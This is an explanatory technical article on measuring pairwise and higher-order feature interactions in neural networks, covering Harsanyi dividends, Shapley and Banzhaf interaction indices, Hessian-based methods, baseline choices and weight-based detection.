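# Detecting higher-order feature interactions in neural networks with interaction graphs

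## Feature interactions, pairwise graphs and groups

A trained neural network often responds to a combination of features in a way that their separate effects do not predict. This joint effect is called a feature interaction. A feature may be part of the input, such as a word or an image patch, or part of the network, such as a neuron. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, so they miss that the praise depends on the two words together. Masking "never" alone turns the model's score negative.

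Interactions among three or more features are higher-order. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley rolls away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Their search linked the error to a joint effect of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that replacing "trolley" with a synonym changed little, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. These two tests don't show whether the error needs all four words, since replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked too.

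A network with 100 features has far too many groups of features to test them all, so researchers often measure interactions between pairs first. They draw the result as an interaction graph, with features as nodes and pairwise interactions as weighted edges, and look in the graph for groups that may act together.

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the idea of an interaction to nineteenth-century crop experiments and to Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance in the 1920s. Functional ANOVA, a later, related method, splits a function into terms for single variables, pairs and larger groups. In game theory, John Harsanyi's dividends similarly split a coalition's payoff among its sub-coalitions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues,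 2024) combines the two traditions in one framework.

### Present and absent features

For one input to a network with a single numerical output, v(S) denotes the output when the features in a set S keep their values and every other feature takes its baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature's absence. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe the baseline as an "absence of signal", such as a blank in place of a word. With n features, v is a table of 2ⁿ rows, one for each possible set S.

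The features in this setup don't have to be inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) treats the attention heads of a language model (components that pass information between positions in the text) as features, and measures their interactions within and across layers.

Whether two features interact, and how strongly, depends on the baseline, which is the value that replaces a removed feature, and on the scale of the output. Suppose f = x1x2 and both features have the value 2. With baseline 0, removing either feature takes the output from 4 to 0, so neither feature has any effect alone and the whole effect is joint. With baseline 1, the four possible outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so each feature adds 1 by itself and only 1 unit remains for the pair. The scale matters because the product x1x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, contains none. For sentiment, Kang and colleagues use the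 logit of the positive class, which is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. For generated text, they measure how probable its original answer is under the model.

### Main effects, second differences and interactions

The main effect of feature i is its effect when everything else is absent:

v({i}) − v(∅)

The same feature may do something different when other features are present. The context is the state of all the other features during a measurement, and C denotes the set of those that are present. For two features i and j in context C, the second difference is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

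Δij(C) = v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C)

It also equals the effect of i with j present minus the effect of i with j absent. Three functions of two binary features (1 for present, 0 for absent) show the possible signs.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second difference** | | **0** | **1** | **−1** |

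The sum has no interaction. In the AND column both main effects are zero, so a method that tested each feature alone, with all others removed, would find no effect. The OR column shows redundancy, since either feature alone produces the full output and adding the second changes nothing. Kang and colleagues found negative interactions of this kind between image patches that showed different parts of the same dog.

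A second difference belongs to one context. The general definition of an interaction covers all contexts at once, and Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, give it in the form that later work on neural networks adopted. Features i and j do not interact in f if f splits into two parts,

f = f₋ᵢ + f₋ⱼ

where f₋ᵢ does not depend on xi and f₋ⱼ does not depend on xj. A larger set I does not interact if f is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of I. If no such sum exists, I is an interaction, and its order is the number of features in it. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, offer the example x1x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4), which has an interaction of order two over {1, 2} and one of order three over {2, 3, 4}.

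For features with two states, a pair interacts exactly when its second difference is non-zero in at least one context. Interactions are harder to detect between features with many possible values, because a table of presence and absence samples only two values of each. For example, x2·sin(πx1) is zero whenever x1 is 0 or 1, so a table built from those two values would show no interaction, although x1 and x2 interact when x1 is between 0 and 1. Sorokina and colleagues warn against confusing interaction with correlation. Two features can be correlated and still have purely additive effects on the output.

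### Harsanyi dividends

If the second difference of a pair changes with the context, some third feature must be involved. Harsanyi dividends sort this out by giving every set of features one number, the part of its joint effect that remains after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), with the sum over every proper subset T of S

The recursion starts from d(∅) = v(∅). The dividend of a single feature is then its main effect, and the dividend of a pair is its second difference with all other features absent. For three features the recursion gives

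d({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅)

and in general the signs alternate with the size of the subset:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), with the sum over every subset T of S

This second formula is the Möbius transform, so many papers call the dividends Möbius coefficients. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) sets out the equivalence. It also shows that if the model is a polynomial and the baseline is 0, the dividend of {1, 2} is exactly the part of the polynomial in which x1 and x2 multiply each other. The dividends keep all the information in v, because the dividends of all subsets of S add up to v(S).

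Second differences and dividends fit together through one identity. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) writes the effect of a single feature in a context as a sum of dividends; applying the same step to a second feature gives

Δij(C) = Σ d(T ∪ {i, j}), with the sum over every subset T of C

With nothing else present, the second difference contains the pair's own dividend and nothing more. Each extra feature in the context lets in the dividends of larger sets. For three features, Δ12(∅) = d({1,2}), while Δ12({3}) = d({1,2}) + d({1,2,3}), and so

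d({1,2,3}) = Δ12({3}) − Δ12(∅)

A three-way dividend is the amount by which the third feature changes the interaction of the other two. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) states that, for a set T of any size, the dividend of T with feature i added equals the dividend of T when i is always present minus the dividend of T when i is always absent.

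A single hidden unit can produce such an effect. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. On binary inputs, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 in the other seven cases, so its only non-zero dividend is that of {1, 2, 3}.

### Heredity, and why the converse fails

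If a set of features interacts, every subset of two or more of those features also interacts. This property, called heredity, makes pairs a useful starting point. To prove it for pairs, let I be a set that contains i and j, and suppose that i and j do not interact. Then f = f₋ᵢ + f₋ⱼ, where the first function leaves out i and the second leaves out j. Since i and j are both members of I, f is a sum of functions that each leave out a member of I, so by definition I is not an interaction. Therefore, if I is an interaction, every pair inside it must interact. The same argument applies to a larger subset J of I, because every member of J is also a member of I.

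Sorokina and colleagues, who credit the observation to Giles Hooker, used it to cut down their search. After testing all pairs, they tested a triple only if all three of its pairs interacted.

The theorem guarantees an interaction only in some context. The pair {1, 2} interacts in x1x2x3 because its second difference is 1 when x3 is present. When x3 is absent, the second difference is 0, and the pair's dividend is also 0. For a product of ten binary features, a given pair has a non-zero second difference only when the other eight are all present, which is one of their 256 possible states. Someone who measured the pair only in other states would conclude that it does not interact, and would then wrongly use heredity to exclude the whole group.

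Butler and colleagues report that when a higher-order interaction is important, its smaller subsets tend to be important too. This related pattern, which they call hierarchy, is a finding about the strength of interactions in trained models, and it can fail. The ReLU unit above is a counterexample if importance is measured by dividends, since all its pair dividends are zero. Heredity holds for every function, but it doesn't set a minimum strength for the pairs.

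The converse of heredity is false, because every pair in a set of three features can interact without the triple interacting. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3. Each term leaves out one of the three features, and a sum of such terms has no three-way interaction by definition. The table compares this function with x1x2x3. Both functions are symmetric in the three features, so each row covers all sets of a given size.

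| Features present | Output of x1x2x3 | Dividend | Output of x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Both functions have the same unweighted graph of interacting pairs, a triangle. The triangle makes {1, 2, 3} a candidate three-way interaction, but it isn't enough to determine whether that interaction exists.

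### Counting the candidates

One hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. *Learning to Understand* (2024) notes that computing all the dividends exactly takes one run of the network for each subset of features, or 2ⁿ runs for n features. With 20 features, that is already 1,048,576 runs. Kang and colleagues say earlier methods for measuring interactions are practical for up to about 20 features, or roughly one sentence when the features are words.

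Pairwise interactions are feasible to compute by comparison. With 100 features, computing the second differences of all 4,950 pairs while all other features are absent takes 5,051 runs: one with no features present, 100 with a single feature and 4,950 with two. But these runs cover only one context for each pair, and each pair has 2⁹⁸ contexts. Practical methods use second differences from a few chosen contexts or weighted averages over many.

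Keeping the list of candidates short reduces false positives as well as computation. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues point out that testing every combination separately produces many false positives. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of non-interacting sets, running it on 161,700 triples with no real interactions would yield about 8,000 of them.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the interaction of each pair of features, in one or more contexts.
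2. Draw the graph, with an edge for each pair whose measured interaction is large enough to count and a weight for its strength.
3. Find groups in the graph, for instance by looking for modules, which are groups of nodes more strongly linked to one another than to the rest. Modularity is a common score for such a division.
4. Test each group for a joint effect beyond that of its pairs, starting with a three-way effect.

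The graph saves a lot of testing when few pairs interact, because heredity then eliminates most triples, but it saves none when every pair interacts. Sorokina and colleagues considered complex interactions rare in real data, though one of their datasets was an exception.

### A running example

Six binary features with baseline 0 are enough to show the procedure and most of its difficulties:

f = x1x2x3 + x4x5x6 + 0.1·x3x4

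The function has two strong three-way interactions and one weak pair that connects them. Its non-zero dividends can be read off the formula: 1 for {1, 2, 3}, 1 for {4, 5, 6} and 0.1 for {3, 4}. With all six features present the output is 2.1. Of the 15 possible pairs, seven interact:

```
1             5
| \         / |
|  3 ----- 4  |
| /         \ |
2             6
```

By heredity, a triple is worth testing only if its three features form a triangle in this graph. Only two of the 20 triples do, so the other 18 need no test. The graph is also connected, meaning a path links every pair of features, but the six features together are not an interaction. The triple {1, 3, 4} is not an interaction either, because features 1 and 4 never appear in the same term.

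The weights on the edges depend on the context.

| Edge | Second difference, all others absent | Second difference, all others present |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–5, 4–6, 5–6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Against an empty background, the graph shows only the weak edge between the two groups and none of the six edges inside them. With all features present, the two triangles stand out clearly. But replacing x1x2x3 with x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 leaves the right-hand column unchanged, although features 1, 2 and 3 no longer have a three-way interaction. In the left-hand column, the entries for 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 rise from 0 to 1.

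## Measuring pairwise interactions between inputs

The second difference of a pair depends on the context, so drawing an interaction graph requires choosing which contexts to use and how to combine the second differences into one number per edge. One family of methods removes inputs and averages second differences over many contexts. Another uses mixed second derivatives, which measure how a small change in one input alters the effect of a small change in another.

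### Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The usual removal-based score for features i and j is a weighted average of their second differences:

I(i, j) = Σ w(|C|) · Δij(C), with the sum over every set C of the other n − 2 features

The weight w depends only on |C|, the number of other features present. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, treat the two best-known indices as cases of this one formula. The Shapley interaction index uses

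w(c) = 1 / ((n − 1) · K(c)), where K(c) is the number of contexts with exactly c features present

Each possible number of present features, from 0 to n − 2, then gets the same total weight. This amounts to picking a size at random and then picking a random context of that size. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight,

w = 1 / 2ⁿ⁻²

which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other features.

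With 100 features, these rules weight contexts very differently. The Shapley index gives a weight of 1/99 to the context where the other 98 features are all absent, and the same weight to the context where they are all present. The Banzhaf index gives each of those contexts a weight of 1/2⁹⁸ and puts about 95% of its total weight on contexts where 40 to 58 of the 98 features are present.

Dividends make the difference easier to see. The dividend of a set T enters Δij(C) only if C contains all the other members of T. A context drawn by the Shapley rule does so with probability 1/(|T| − 1), and one drawn by the Banzhaf rule with probability 1/2^(|T|−2). So, with both sums over every set T that contains i and j,

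Shapley index = Σ d(T) / (|T| − 1)

Banzhaf index = Σ d(T) / 2^(|T|−2)

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld describe the Shapley weight as splitting T's dividend equally among T's members, with the pair counted as a single player.

In the running example, both indices give 0.5 to each of the six edges inside the triangles and 0.1 to the edge 3–4. They therefore detect the triangles, which measurements in the all-absent context missed. But replacing x1x2x3 with 0.5·(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) would leave every score unchanged, so these averages can't distinguish a three-way interaction from three pairwise ones.

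### How often a large AND shows up

An AND of k binary features equals their product, so any two of them have a second difference of 1 only when the other k − 2 are present. If a fair coin flip sets each of those other features, they are all present with probability 1/2^(k−2), or 1 in 256 for k = 10. A 95% chance of detecting the interaction then requires 766 random contexts, or about 3,000 runs of the network at four runs per context. Testing the pair with all other features present always detects the interaction and takes four runs.

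The Shapley index does better here because it puts more weight on nearly full contexts. It gives a pair in the ten-way AND a score of 1/9, compared with 1/256 for the Banzhaf index, and 26 contexts sampled with its weights are enough for the same 95% chance of detecting the interaction.

No single context suits every function. In an OR of ten features, a pair has a non-zero second difference only when the other eight are all absent. Archipelago, which a later section covers, measures each pair twice, once with all the other features present and once with them all absent.

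A drawback of the Shapley interaction index is that its pairwise scores can add up to more than the function's output. The ten-way AND has 45 pairs that each score 1/9, for a total of 5, but its output never exceeds 1. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), who present the *shapiq* software package for computing such indices, describe variants whose scores up to a chosen order add up to the total change in output. One variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, divides each larger group's dividend equally among the group's pairs when the chosen order is two. Each pair in the ten-way AND then scores 1/45, so large groups look fainter in the graph. Another variant, the faithful Shapley index, uses weighted least squares to find the scores that best reproduce the network's outputs.

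Muschalik and colleagues also tested how well such scores reproduce the outputs of real models. Adding pairwise scores to single-feature scores made the reproduction much more accurate. When one large interaction dominated a synthetic function, reproducing it well required higher-order scores.

### Parity and cancelling signs

Signed averages can miss an interaction completely. Take three inputs with values +1 or −1 and the output f = x1x2x3, known as three-way parity. Let +1 stand for present and −1 for absent. The second difference of inputs 1 and 2 is

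x3 − (−x3) − (−x3) + x3 = 4·x3

The interaction between the first two inputs is +4 when the third input is +1 and −4 when it is −1. With three features, both indices weight these two contexts equally, so the average is 0. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the graph has no edges even though every pair interacts in every context. Averaging the squared interactions instead gives 16 for each pair.

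For four-way parity, the Banzhaf score is again 0, while the Shapley score is 4/3. The contexts with zero, one and two other inputs present give +4, −4 and +4, and the Shapley index weights those three sizes equally. With five inputs, these terms cancel and the Shapley score is also 0, so whether the index detects the interaction depends on the number of inputs.

### The total interaction index

Functional ANOVA leads to a score that uses squares. It treats the inputs as random variables and writes f as a sum of terms f_u, one for each set u of features. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. *On ANOVA decompositions of kernels and Gaussian random field paths* (Ginsbourger, Roustant and colleagues, 2014) gives each term as an alternating sum, much like the Möbius transform, but functional ANOVA averages over the values of an absent feature, while the Möbius transform sets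 it to a fixed baseline.

If the inputs are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of f. The total interaction index, which Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt present in *Total Interaction Index*, collects the variance of every term that involves both features:

D(i, j) = Σ Var(f_u), with the sum over every set u that contains i and j

Estimating D does not require the separate terms. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) points out that the same quantity, also known as superset importance, is the mean square of a contrast. For a pair, the contrast is a second difference between randomly drawn values:

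D(i, j) = ¼ · E[(f(xi, xj, r) − f(zi, xj, r) − f(xi, zj, r) + f(zi, zj, r))²]

Here xi and zi are two independent draws of feature i, xj and zj are two independent draws of feature j, and r contains random values of all the other features. The index therefore weights each context by its probability under the input distribution. If each feature has two equally likely states, the contexts are the Banzhaf contexts, and D is one sixteenth of the mean squared second difference.

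| Function | Shapley index of a pair | Banzhaf index of a pair | Mean squared second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1x2x3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND of ten inputs | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Three-way parity (±1) | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Squared terms cannot cancel, so D is zero only if the pair has no interaction on any input that the distribution can produce. However, D has no sign and doesn't separate synergy from redundancy. Sampling can also still miss interactions that occur only in rare contexts. In the ten-way AND, a pair's total interaction index is about a quarter of the function's variance, but an estimate from 100 random contexts will usually be exactly zero.

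If D = 0 for a pair of inputs, then by heredity no larger set containing that pair interacts either. *META-ANOVA* (2024) uses a derivative-based score with the same property to discard all those larger sets at once. A high score may come from an interaction in a larger set that contains the pair, so the method needs a further step to find which interactions are real.

### Estimating the indices with a limited number of runs

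Muschalik and colleagues computed exact indices from the full table of outputs for problems with up to 16 features, which took up to 65,536 runs per problem. For 100 features, even a simple scheme that samples 100 contexts for each of the 4,950 pairs takes 1.98 million runs, at four runs per context. Better estimators use each run to estimate interactions for many pairs.

Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order and adds them one at a time. Each pair of neighbours in the order gives a second difference, with the features before them as the context. As Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) explain in *SVARM-IQ*, each ordering updates few scores because it covers only neighbouring pairs. With 100 features, one ordering covers 99 pairs and takes about 200 model runs, even if the method reuses every output. On average, a given pair gets one update per 50 orderings, or about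 10,000 model runs.

SHAP-IQ splits the second differences into individual model outputs, each with its own sign and weight. For any pair of features, the output v(T) of a set T has a plus sign if T contains both features or neither, and a minus sign if it contains exactly one. SHAP-IQ draws random sets, multiplies each output by its sign and weight for the pair, and divides by the probability of drawing that set. Each model run therefore updates the estimates for every pair.

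The weakness of this approach is noise. If one feature adds 100 to the output and the interactions are around 1, the 100 is added to every pair's estimate in some runs and subtracted in others, and it cancels only over many runs. Thies and colleagues show that, when all set sizes are equally likely, the variance of a pair's estimate is at most proportional to M²·n/m, where M is the largest absolute output and m is the number of runs. For triples, the bound grows with n² instead of n.

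SVARM-IQ, the method of Kolpaczki and colleagues, reduces the noise by sorting runs into groups. For each pair and each number of other features present, it keeps four averages: the output with both features, with only i, with only j, and with neither. Each run contributes to exactly one of the four for every pair, so again every run helps estimate all the pairs. When the budget allows, the method also evaluates all the very small and very large feature sets, since there are few of them.

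KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression to find the single-feature and pairwise scores whose sums best match the outputs for the sampled feature sets. With 100 features, it must fit a constant, 100 single-feature scores and 4,950 pairwise scores, so it needs at least about 5,000 runs to determine them all. Thies and colleagues describe the method as accurate but say it needs too many runs and too much computation for large problems.

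| Estimator | What one run contributes, with 100 features | Error in the *shapiq* benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Part of an ordering that updates 99 of 4,950 pairs | Moderate |
| SHAP-IQ | A noisy update for every pair | Moderate |
| SVARM-IQ | An update to one of 396 averages for every pair | Lowest where the output depends strongly on how many features are present |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | One data point in a regression with 5,051 unknowns | Among the lowest for explaining single predictions |

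Muschalik and colleagues compared estimators on the 100 problems in the *shapiq* benchmark, measuring each estimator's mean squared error and how many of the five largest scores it found. The ranking varied greatly between applications. Regression methods did best at explaining individual predictions, which is the relevant case for an interaction graph of one input. SVARM-IQ and its single-feature counterpart did best at valuing training data, where the output depends heavily on the amount of data. Regression methods lost accuracy when higher-order interactions dominated, which is a concern for anyone using pairs to find larger groups.

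Thies and colleagues ran a newer comparison on 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and graphs. Their own method had the lowest errors with both small and large budgets. It fits a simpler model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, to the sampled runs, and is covered in a later section. KernelSHAP-IQ had been the strongest of the four estimators above at large budgets. Several of the researchers worked on both benchmarks and on some of the competing estimators, so an independent comparison would be useful. The newer benchmark used exhaustive evaluation only for problems with at most 25 features. For larger problems, it got exact answers from models with special structure, such as decision trees, and errors measured on those models may not be a good guide to errors on a long text.

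How the sets are drawn can matter as much as the choice of estimator. A random set contains all ten members of a ten-way AND on average once in 1,024 runs if each feature is present with probability one half, but once in 11 if all set sizes are equally likely.

### The input Hessian

For inputs with continuous values, the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xi∂xj is the second difference for a tiny step h in each input, divided by h²:

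[f(xi + h, xj + h) − f(xi + h, xj) − f(xi, xj + h) + f(xi, xj)] / h²

The input Hessian is the matrix of all these derivatives. Each is computed at the original input, with every other feature at its real value, so the method needs neither a baseline nor masked inputs. It also takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives in a network, can produce one row of the matrix at a time. About 100 passes cover all 4,950 pairs of 100 features.

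If f is twice differentiable, two inputs interact exactly when their mixed derivative is non-zero somewhere. Derivatives can reveal interactions that removal misses, such as the one in the earlier example x2·sin(πx1), whose mixed derivative π·cos(πx1) equals π at x1 = 0. They can also miss interactions when a unit's output is nearly flat around the current input, because the derivative there is close to zero even though removing the features would change the output a lot.

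### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions where the output is a linear function of the inputs. A linear function's second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian is zero inside each region and undefined on the boundaries between them. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which introduced Integrated Hessians, notes that earlier Hessian-based methods fail to detect any interaction in such networks.

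Mixed derivatives can miss interactions in ReLU networks. For the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the second difference between inputs 1 and 2 is 1 when each changes from 0 to 1, yet the mixed derivative is zero on both sides of the line x1 + x2 = 1. The interaction comes entirely from the change in slope at that line.

The common remedy replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

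SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

A large β makes the curve nearly identical to ReLU, but the second derivative is then close to zero outside a thin strip around the boundary. Reducing β widens this strip but changes the network more. For the unit above, at the input x1 = x2 = 1, the mixed derivative is about 0.197 with β = 1 and about 0.00045 with β = 10. An edge's score can therefore depend on the choice of β, which has nothing to do with what the network learned.

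*SmoothHess* (2023) leaves the network unchanged and smooths its output by averaging over small random changes to the input. Stein's lemma gives the Hessian of that average from first derivatives, which ReLU networks have. Instead of choosing β, the user chooses the size of the random changes, which is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the input. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for building larger sets that a later section covers, uses another smooth approximation of ReLU because it produced less noisy explanations than SoftPlus.

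A network can also use a smooth activation function from the start. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that performs about as well in practice. On ten synthetic functions, they measured AUC, the probability that a true interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. Their method averaged 0.975, compared with 0.892 for an earlier derivative method with SoftPlus and 0.92 for a method that infers interactions from the network's weights. The two derivative methods also took derivatives at different inputs, so GELU may not account for the whole improvement.

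### Integrated Hessians

A Hessian at one point says little about the effect of removing a feature entirely. Integrated Hessians addresses this by adding up derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It extends Integrated Gradients, which scores a single feature i by multiplying its total change by its average first derivative along that line:

IGi = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα

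where x is the input and b the baseline. Integrated Hessians treats this score as a function of x and applies the same procedure to it again, for a second feature j. For two different features the result is

IHij = (xi − bi)(xj − bj) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αγ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (b + αγ(x − b)) dα dγ

For f = x1x2, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of 0, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the Integrated Hessians scores IH12 and IH21 are each 4 · ¼ = 1. The remaining 2 units of the output go to the two features' scores with themselves. The second difference between baseline and input is 4, so the entire output is a joint effect, but Integrated Hessians attributes only half of it to the interaction between the features.

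All the contexts lie on one line, along which every feature moves from its baseline to its actual value at the same rate. For a product of k inputs that are all 1, with baseline 0, each entry is 1/k², or 1/100 for ten inputs. The entries shrink much more slowly than the Banzhaf index as k grows, because the line always ends with every feature present. Positive and negative interactions can still cancel. For three-way parity, on the line from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1), each pair's score is −1/9, although the pair's second differences are +4 and −4.

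In practice, sums over points on the line approximate the integrals. *Explaining Explanations* proves that, for a one-layer SoftPlus network, the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to β². Lowering β makes the network smoother, so the analysis needs less computation, but the smoother network differs more from the original.

### Averaging Hessians over a dataset

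A graph of the network's general behaviour needs a single score for each pair of inputs across all examples. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) compares ways to calculate this score by averaging the Hessian over examples. It uses a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over each weight instead of a fixed value. Repeating the calculation with different draws of the weights gives every interaction score an uncertainty interval. A separate linear part of the model handles main effects.

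Cui and colleagues defined three ways to average the Hessian over the data. The expected absolute Hessian takes the absolute value at each data point before averaging, so nothing cancels. The absolute expected Hessian averages first, so noise cancels, but so do genuine interactions of opposite sign. The group expected Hessian divides the data into clusters of nearby points, averages within each cluster, and then takes a weighted average of the absolute values of those cluster averages. It equals the absolute expected Hessian when there is only one cluster, and the expected absolute Hessian when each data point has its own cluster.

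Shuffling the target values of three datasets 500 times destroyed any real interactions, so any pair detected afterwards was a false positive. A pair counted as detected if its 95% interval excluded zero, so a well-calibrated method should flag about 5% of pairs.

| Dataset | Average first | Average within clusters | Absolute values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
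| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

Absolute values make this test unreliable because positive and negative noise can't cancel. Their average is positive even when no interaction exists, so the interval may exclude zero. Squared scores from noisy measurements have the same problem, including an estimate of the total interaction index from a fitted model. The threshold for either kind of score therefore has to come from a comparison, such as one with shuffled data.

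Averaging first, by contrast, can miss real interactions. In simulations with seven real interactions, it missed two whose positive and negative regions canceled out. In the bike-sharing data, it missed the interaction between hour and working day, even though demand peaks at different hours on working days and days off.

Clustering works if nearby data points have interactions of the same sign, but this fails for parity. In ten-way parity, changing any one of the other eight inputs reverses the sign of a pair's interaction, so each cluster would have to fix all eight, which takes 256 clusters. Cui and colleagues used between 9 and 15 clusters on their real datasets.

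Averages of squared derivatives also connect the two families of methods. *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening* (Roustant, Fruth and colleagues, 2014) uses them to find pairs that don't matter with less computation. The total interaction index is at most a constant times the mean squared mixed derivative. For independent inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the constant is 1/π⁴. With f = x1x2, the bound is about 0.0103 and the true index is 1/144, or about 0.0069. A low average therefore guarantees a weak interaction, provided the function is smooth. For an unsmoothed ReLU network, the mixed derivatives would be zero almost everywhere and the guarantee would fail.

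### Baselines and unrealistic inputs

Removal-based scores and Integrated Hessians both depend on the baseline, which can change even the order of the interactions found. For f = x1x2x3 with all three inputs at 2, the only non-zero dividend with baseline 0 is 8, for the whole triple. With baseline 1, every dividend is 1, including those of single features and pairs. The second difference of a pair with baseline 0 is 0 when the third feature is absent and 8 when it is present. With baseline 1, these values are 1 and 2. Measuring each pair with the third feature absent would therefore give a graph with no edges for baseline 0 and a triangle for baseline 1.

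Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Most Banzhaf contexts blank out about half the words in a sentence, which is rare in ordinary text. Training may have put few constraints on the network's output for such inputs, so a large second difference can reflect behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

Many methods therefore fill in missing features with values from the data. Muschalik and colleagues include two versions in their package. One of them, marginal imputation, takes the missing values from other examples regardless of the features that remain. This avoids an arbitrary blank value, but the combinations can still be unrealistic. In a dataset of California houses, for example, combining the latitude of a house in San Francisco with the longitude of one in San Diego gives a house in the Nevada desert.

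Conditional imputation draws the missing values from examples that are consistent with the features still present. The inputs stay realistic, but the scores then mix the network's behaviour with correlations in the data. Suppose two binary inputs are always equal, each value is equally common, and both are 1 in the example of interest. Three different networks could fit such data perfectly:

| Network | Second difference, baseline 0 | Second difference, conditional imputation |
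|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x1x2 | 1 | −0.5 |

With conditional imputation, knowing either input reveals the other, so the output is 1 when one or both are present and averages 0.5 when neither is. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for all three networks, including one that ignores x2. The fixed baseline distinguishes them, but only by using inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. A fixed baseline or marginal imputation is better for a graph of what the network computes, because correlation alone can produce an edge between two features under conditional imputation.

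Functional ANOVA requires the same choice. Its standard form assumes independent inputs, which in practice means combining values from different examples. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (Agrawal and Broderick, 2021) uses a version for correlated inputs, in which each term contains only variation that functions of smaller subsets of its inputs can't explain. This decomposition is still unique under mild conditions, but the variances of its terms may not add up to the output's total variance, so the total interaction index can no longer be interpreted as a share of that variance.

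The input Hessian requires no masked inputs, but it describes only small changes. A middle option is to remove the pair and only a few other features, which keeps the inputs close to the original. This also works well in text for an AND over many features, though it would miss the redundancy of an OR. Repeating the measurement with a second baseline takes twice as many runs and shows which edges depend on the choice of baseline.

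## Finding interactions in a network's weights

The scores in the previous section require running a network, or taking its derivatives, at chosen inputs. Two older methods use the trained weights to detect interactions instead. Tsang and colleagues introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID) in 2017. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Persistence Interaction Detection (PID). Both were designed for feedforward networks, in which each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it.

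### Where inputs can meet

Inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit, because a weighted sum creates no interactions. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If none of those units depends on every member of a set I of inputs, the output is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of I, so by definition I is not an interaction.

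Inputs that share a unit usually do interact, but later layers can cancel the effect. For example,

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) = x1 + x2

Both inputs reach both units, yet the result is additive.

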